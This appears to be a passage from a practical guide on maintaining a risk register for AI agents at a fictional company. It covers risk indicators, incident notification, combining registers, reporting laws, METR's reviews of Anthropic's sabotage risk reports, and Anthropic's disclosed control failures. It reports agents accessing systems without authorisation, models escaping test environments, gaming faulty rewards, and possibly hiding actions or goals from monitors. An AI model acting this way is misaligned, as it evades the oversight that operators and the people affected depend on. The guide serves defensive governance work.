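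Oakmere starts with its scenarios, then uses the ten principles to look for missing controls. The lead notes next to each control the causes it has been tested against. A control can lower the estimated residual risk from a misaligned agent only if it limits the agent's reach or has caught changes that testers planted and tried to hide.

### Choosing a base

A company should usually build on the standard it already uses, because its staff know the forms and its auditors will check them. Adopting a second framework just for agents would take months, while most of the additions below take days or weeks. For companies that use CSF 2.0, the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile already links it to AI risk management by building on both it and the AI Risk Management Framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

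A small firm that has not adopted a management standard can start with the draft risk register from Khoo and colleagues. They rank their recommended controls in three levels, and the firm can begin with the most basic level, which they consider mandatory. The firm should copy the relevant risks into the 12-field template from Quinn and colleagues, so that each risk has an owner and a response.

| Starting point | Base document | Additions that matter most | What remains uncovered |
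|---|---|---|---|
| Certified to ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 27005 | Scenarios based on what each agent's task rewards; limits on agents' permissions, with a tested stop; an impact assessment for people outside the company | Goals that nobody can infer from the task; the likelihood of concealed actions |
| Uses NIST CSF | CSF 2.0, with the latest draft of the Cyber AI Profile | A form for uninstructed actions; a separate, short-lived identity for each agent; a named person who can stop it | Harm an agent does within its legitimate permissions; effects on people outside the company |
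| Follows ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 23894 for the method | Uninstructed actions in the impact assessment; security controls on credentials and permissions; live checks | Whether the vendor's model has unintended goals; whether the company's own tolerance is sensible |
| Small firm with no standard | The draft register from Khoo and colleagues | A list of agents with owners and reach; firm limits on payments, deletions and deployments; a stop that somebody has timed | Harms without a published case or study; faults that only an outside tester would find |

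## Keeping the register current and having it checked

Oakmere's register describes the company as it was in September 2026. Since then the company has changed its agents' access and limits, and the vendor may change the model. The lead therefore needs a list of events that reopen an entry, measurements that give early warning, and someone outside the team to check the work.

### What reopens an entry

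| Event | What the owner checks again | Example at Oakmere |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The likelihood in every entry that shares the model | The vendor replaces version 4.2, which affects A1 to A8 |
| New tool, permission or instruction | The agent's reach and its worst case | The support agent gets an email account |
| New use | Whether the scenarios still cover the agent's work | The payments agent starts to issue refunds |
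| Incident elsewhere | Whether the same thing could happen here | Another company's agents misuse a service for installing software |
| Lapsed evidence | Every estimate that relied on it | The evidence for A1 lapses on 25 March 2027 |
| Failed check or false vendor claim | Every entry that relies on that control or claim | A revoked credential keeps working |

An agent can keep working while its entry is reopened. Oakmere gives the owner five working days to confirm or change the estimate. If the agent itself has changed, it works with less access until the owner has done so.

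A new use is the easiest event to miss because it may involve no technical change. If support staff start asking the support agent which customers deserve a refund, the agent's permissions and model stay the same. Once a month, the lead asks each owner what their agent does now that it didn't do a month ago.

Too many incidents happen at other companies to reopen an entry for each one. The lead spends up to 15 minutes on each incident report. The lead reopens an entry only if Oakmere's agent could do the same with its current access and no live check has shown that a control would block it. The Hugging Face incident meets both conditions because Oakmere's sandbox also uses a service to install software, and nobody has checked whether agents can leave messages there.

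A review can also lead a company to relax a control. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) advises leaders to ask whether their limits are too strict, since a company that takes too little risk gives up benefits. It also suggests checking monthly that each risk still has the right owner, and reviewing priorities at the risk committee's regular meetings, such as every quarter. If a risk changes faster than that, the company should measure it more often. For example, a quarterly review would be too slow for an agent whose vendor changes the model every six weeks.

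### Five indicators for Oakmere

Key risk indicators can warn the lead of problems between reviews. Quinn and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, which show that a limit is close, from lagging ones, which show that the company has already passed it. In their example, a company allows 14 days to fix critical software flaws on its most important systems. The leading indicator counts systems still unfixed after 10 days, and the lagging indicator counts those unfixed after 15. The company can leave the leading indicator for its next regular report, but it needs to report the lagging one straight away.

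Oakmere sets its own warning level and limit for each of its five indicators rather than taking them from a standard.

| Indicator | Warning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' actions that appear in the logs | Below 99.9% | Below 99%, or any payment, deployment or deletion missing |
| Time from the decision to stop an agent to its last action | Over 5 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
| Share of the last 80 planted changes that approvers rejected | Below 85% | Below 75% |
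| Unsanctioned actions in the last 1,000 randomly chosen coding tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Entries with old evidence | An entry is within 30 days of its lapse date and nobody has booked a review | An entry has lapsed and the agent still has full access |

The lead can't tell from the agent's log alone what is missing, so they compare it with records that the agent can't change. If the bank has a record of 48 payments and the agent's log has 47, the log is missing one. The coding agent does about 3,300 tasks a month, and a log that is 99% complete could leave out 33. An agent hiding its actions could choose which 33 to omit, so the limit on missing entries is stricter for the most serious actions.

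The time to stop an agent includes any period when it can still act using its credentials. In September's live check, the coding agent's credential kept working for 40 minutes after it was revoked, so this indicator is above its limit from the start and stays there until the engineers fix the fault and repeat the check.

The test of approvers needs 80 planted changes because a test with 20 gives the wrong result too often. The pass mark is 75%. With 20 changes, approvers who really catch 80% of harmful changes would fail by chance about one time in five, and approvers who catch only 60% would pass about one time in eight. With 80 changes, the better approvers would fail about one time in ten, and the weaker ones would almost never pass. Oakmere plants 20 changes each quarter and combines the results from the last four quarters. Until it has a full year of results, it treats a low score in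 any single quarter as a reason to test again.

The same reasoning applies to unsanctioned actions, where the central estimate of 20 a year implies an average of 0.5 in every 1,000 tasks. If that estimate is right, the lead would find one or more in 1,000 tasks about 39% of the time, so finding one is only a warning. The lead would find three or more about 1.4% of the time, so that would be good evidence that the estimate was too low.

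When an indicator passes its limit, the lead tells the chief executive the same day, and the agent again needs approval for its actions.

### Detection and notification

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on the date in August, and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

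Monitoring can shorten the time to discovery, but it can't shorten the wait while managers and lawyers decide whom to tell. Oakmere's entries have a field for the time to detection and nothing on what happens next, so the lead adds the missing details. For A5 and A9, they look like this:

| Field | A5: coding agent enters another organisation's system | A9: support agent gives out customer records |
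|---|---|---|
| Check that would find it | Daily review of outgoing connections | The vendor's monitoring; Oakmere's own database log |
| Longest likely time to detection | Two working days if the connection is in the network log; otherwise unknown | Unknown until the vendor answers |
| Who needs to know | The other organisation, the insurer and Oakmere's lawyer | Affected customers, the regulator and the insurer |
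| Who decides, and how soon | The chief executive, within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | The head of customer support, within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion |
| How long to keep logs | 400 days | 400 days |

The 24-hour notice period starts when Oakmere suspects an incident, because confirming what happened can take weeks. An early notice can list what Oakmere doesn't know yet, and it lets the other organisation start saving its own logs.

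The lead works out how long to keep logs by adding the longest likely times for detection, notification and investigation. With the 84 days from the Medicare case and 30 days to investigate, the minimum is 114 days. But the hidden change in A1 could go unnoticed for a year, so Oakmere keeps all its agent logs for about 400 days.

Delay can also raise the impact estimate. If the support agent gave out ten customers' records a day, Oakmere would have 20 affected customers after two days and 840 after 84 days. The $200,000 estimate for a serious loss doesn't allow for a delay that long, so the lead adds a higher figure to A9.

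An entry shouldn't rely on somebody else's announcement for detection. Anthropic found its April break-ins only after an announcement from OpenAI, and the office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a published letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. If Oakmere would hear of an event only through the news, the time to detection is "unknown".

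### Combining several registers

Oakmere can manage with one register. In a larger organisation, each important system may have its own, and leaders need to see the total. Quinn and colleagues describe how to combine them:

1. Copy all the entries into one place, with IDs that show which register each came from.
2. Convert them to the same columns and scales, for example by changing "high", "moderate" and "low" to 1, 2 and 3.
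3. Merge duplicates, remove items that aren't really risks, such as audit findings, and find out why two owners treated the same risk differently.
4. Send the main risks up to a register for the whole organisation, which also covers matters such as credit and market risk. Leaders then choose a short list of top priorities from it.

This process can hide the risk from a shared model. Suppose Oakmere belonged to a group of ten companies, each running an agent on the same model. Each company records a 5% yearly chance of losing $500,000, an exposure of $25,000. A loss above the group's risk capacity of $3 million could threaten its survival.

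The ten exposures add up to $250,000 a year. As with the coding agent's shared fault, a link between the failures does not change the average but makes a disastrous year much more likely.

| How the failures happen | Average loss a year | Chance of losing more than $3 million in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are independent | $250,000 | About 1 in 12 million |
| One fault always affects all ten | $250,000 | 1 in 20 |
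| Each company's 5% is 1 point from a shared fault and about 4 points from its own | About $250,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Even in the last row, where only a fifth of each company's risk comes from the shared fault, the chance of exceeding capacity is more than 100,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. The group can therefore tell that the link matters without estimating it precisely.

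Several steps that Quinn and colleagues describe could make this worse. They let managers drop small risks before passing a register upwards, and a cutoff of $100,000 in exposure would remove all ten entries. They also let managers drop columns that the higher register doesn't use, which could include the model version, the only sign that the entries are linked. If a manager merged the ten entries into one and averaged their impacts, the new entry would list an impact of $500,000, although the shared fault would cost $5 million.

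Quinn and colleagues warn that the risk to an organisation isn't necessarily the sum of the risks in its registers. They let each organisation choose how to combine scores, and they mention adding up exposures as one option. For agents, the group should keep the model column at every level and add an entry for each widely used model, giving the loss if every agent on it failed at once. It should do this before anyone removes the small risks.

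### Reporting and audit duties

As of December 2026, most of the new AI reporting laws applied to the companies that develop the most capable models. Ordinary deployers had fewer duties, some of which would take effect later.

| Law | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. | Deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, this starts on 2 December 2027. |
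| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026, frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. | No reporting duty for a company that only uses a model |
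| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. | No reporting duty for a company that only uses a model |

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Oakmere's three agents, which write code, pay invoices and answer customers, probably aren't high-risk, but an agent that chose which job applicants to interview would be. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

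Oakmere's lawyer should check Illinois's SB 315 separately, including who has to arrange an audit, who has to report and from what date.

Older laws also apply to deployers. If an agent leaks personal data about people in the EU, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the leak to tell the regulator under data protection law. Listed companies in the US have to disclose their material risks to investors. Quinn and colleagues point out that a company with quarterly disclosures needs to update every register they are based on at least quarterly.

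A developer's report to a government may never reach its customers, so Oakmere can't rely on these laws to hear about a problem with the model it uses. The lead asks for a contract term that requires the vendor to tell Oakmere about any incident involving Oakmere's model version that it reports to a regulator.

Published risk reports aren't necessarily legal filings. Anthropic's February Risk Report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the definition in California's law to separate compliance documents. The report is therefore the wrong document for a deployer to file as proof of its vendor's legal compliance.

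### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's reports

A company that writes its own risk assessment has reasons to prefer a favourable conclusion. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments between October 2025 and May 2026, and each time agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

#### October 2025

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the parts withheld from the public, as well as an internal critique of the report and sample data from Anthropic's tests. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one employee before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

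The list of assumptions led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It was less convinced that Anthropic's tests would reveal misaligned goals, because the model might recognise a test or have goals that it never wrote down. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

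#### March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again saw all five hidden passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. METR knew of misbehaviour, none of it severe, that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

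METR also found that the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was weak, and recommended extending the monitoring of Anthropic's coding agents from 10% of their use to nearly all of it. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had problems with its method and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. When one of Oakmere's live checks turns out to be faulty, Oakmere can likewise rely slightly less on its result and expect slightly more undiscovered errors in the other checks.

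After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

#### May 2026

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

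METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen it, and so would somebody who thought it was zero.
- The title and wording suggested that the purpose was to rule the ability out. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't follow up in the same way with people who had given reassuring answers.
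- People are often poor judges of how much AI affects their work, as METR had found in its own earlier research.

Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's report counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still speed up dramatically if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction. It also wanted an explicit argument for the assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

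METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the original report. Its own tests had shown limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic was expected to correct the survey count, so METR published a second version of the review without that complaint. Both versions include METR's criticisms of the survey's design. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

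#### What a smaller company can copy

Oakmere's estimates also depend partly on staff opinion, including the assumption that 1 in 100 unsanctioned actions causes a serious loss. The lead now asks each engineer to write down a percentage before any discussion, and follows up with all of them or none. METR also advised Anthropic to state which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion. The lead adds a line to each entry identifying that evidence. The estimate in A1, for example, depends most on whether reviewers can recognise a harmful change.

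A reviewer's independence has limits too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic had the right to block publication of the two 2026 reviews but didn't use it. The only redaction, in March, made the description of one minor issue less revealing. METR says it wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review. METR also couldn't check everything it was told. In 2025, for instance, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

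Outside review isn't automatic, even at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but hadn't, and he thinks it should next time.

Oakmere can't afford a review on METR's scale. It pays a consultant for two days a year to read the full register, choose three entries, and ask for the evidence behind each one. The consultant can interview any employee without a manager present and reports to the chief executive, not the security lead. The contract lets Oakmere correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

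### Controls that Anthropic found weren't working

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed several gaps in its own controls. The Next Web reports that one of these was a filter meant to block dangerous requests, which had not run on some contractor traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The February Risk Report, published during that time, listed filters of this kind among Anthropic's safeguards and rated the risk they address as "very low but not negligible". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company later revised the February rating and also gave a new one.

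A company that finds a gap like this should do the same, because leaders may have accepted other risks based on the old rating. At Oakmere, the lead would mark the affected period in the entry and tell whoever signed the acceptance.

A missing control is hard to notice by waiting for alerts. A working filter that averages one alert a month will still raise none in about 37% of months. The lead therefore sends a harmless test through each control every week. The test has to cover every route, because Anthropic's filter was missing from only some of the traffic, and a test on the main route could have passed.

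Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes other weaknesses. In the tests that led to its July disclosures, Anthropic had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A large security effort earlier in the year had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

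Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, including ones that rewarded a model for cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these alerts as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. A company that counts only "resolved" alerts wouldn't see this problem, so once a quarter Oakmere's lead asks somebody who wasn't involved to review ten dismissed alerts.

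After these discoveries, Anthropic began using a monitor that can block attempts to escape a test environment. It also now asks its outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before every evaluation, and advises them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model may find that a statement like "You do not have internet access" is false. Oakmere can easily use the same phrasing in the coding agent's instructions, although an instruction doesn't replace a network block.

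In a separate account of the incidents, Anthropic says that its checks of the models before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured challenge that the model can't solve within the rules, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. A deployer should therefore be cautious about lowering a risk's likelihood just because the vendor tested the model.

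Anthropic's disclosures show that a company with far more specialists than Oakmere can be wrong for months about whether a control is running. They aren't evidence that Anthropic's controls were worse than other companies', because most deployers never publish this kind of information.

### Signs of a failing register

A register can look complete long after people have stopped using it. An outsider can often tell within an hour whether it is still in use, even without knowing much about AI.

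The easiest check is whether anything in the register changes. If no rating ever goes up and no entry ever closes, owners are probably copying the old figures forward. Oakmere reviews nine entries every quarter, which makes 36 reviews a year. If each review had a 10% chance of changing a rating, there would be no changes in only about 2% of years. Ratings that only go down are also suspicious, especially if they fall shortly before each board meeting.

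Ratings without evidence are another sign. The checker can pick three entries and ask where each likelihood rating came from. "We discussed it" isn't enough, but "unknown" can be a good answer if the entry explains why nobody has been able to measure the risk.

To find owners without authority, the checker can ask each one to remove a permission from the agent that day. An owner who has to ask another department fails the test. Quinn and colleagues want the register to name both the role and the person, which makes it easier to notice when an owner has left the company. One person who owns 40 entries probably doesn't have time to manage them, even with the authority to do so.

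The most serious warning sign is a control that nobody has tested. Many registers list "monitoring" or "human approval" against every risk, with no record of whether either has stopped anything. Oakmere's register already lists which causes each control's tests covered, and the lead adds the date and result of the last live check, because a control without a dated check can't justify a lower residual risk.
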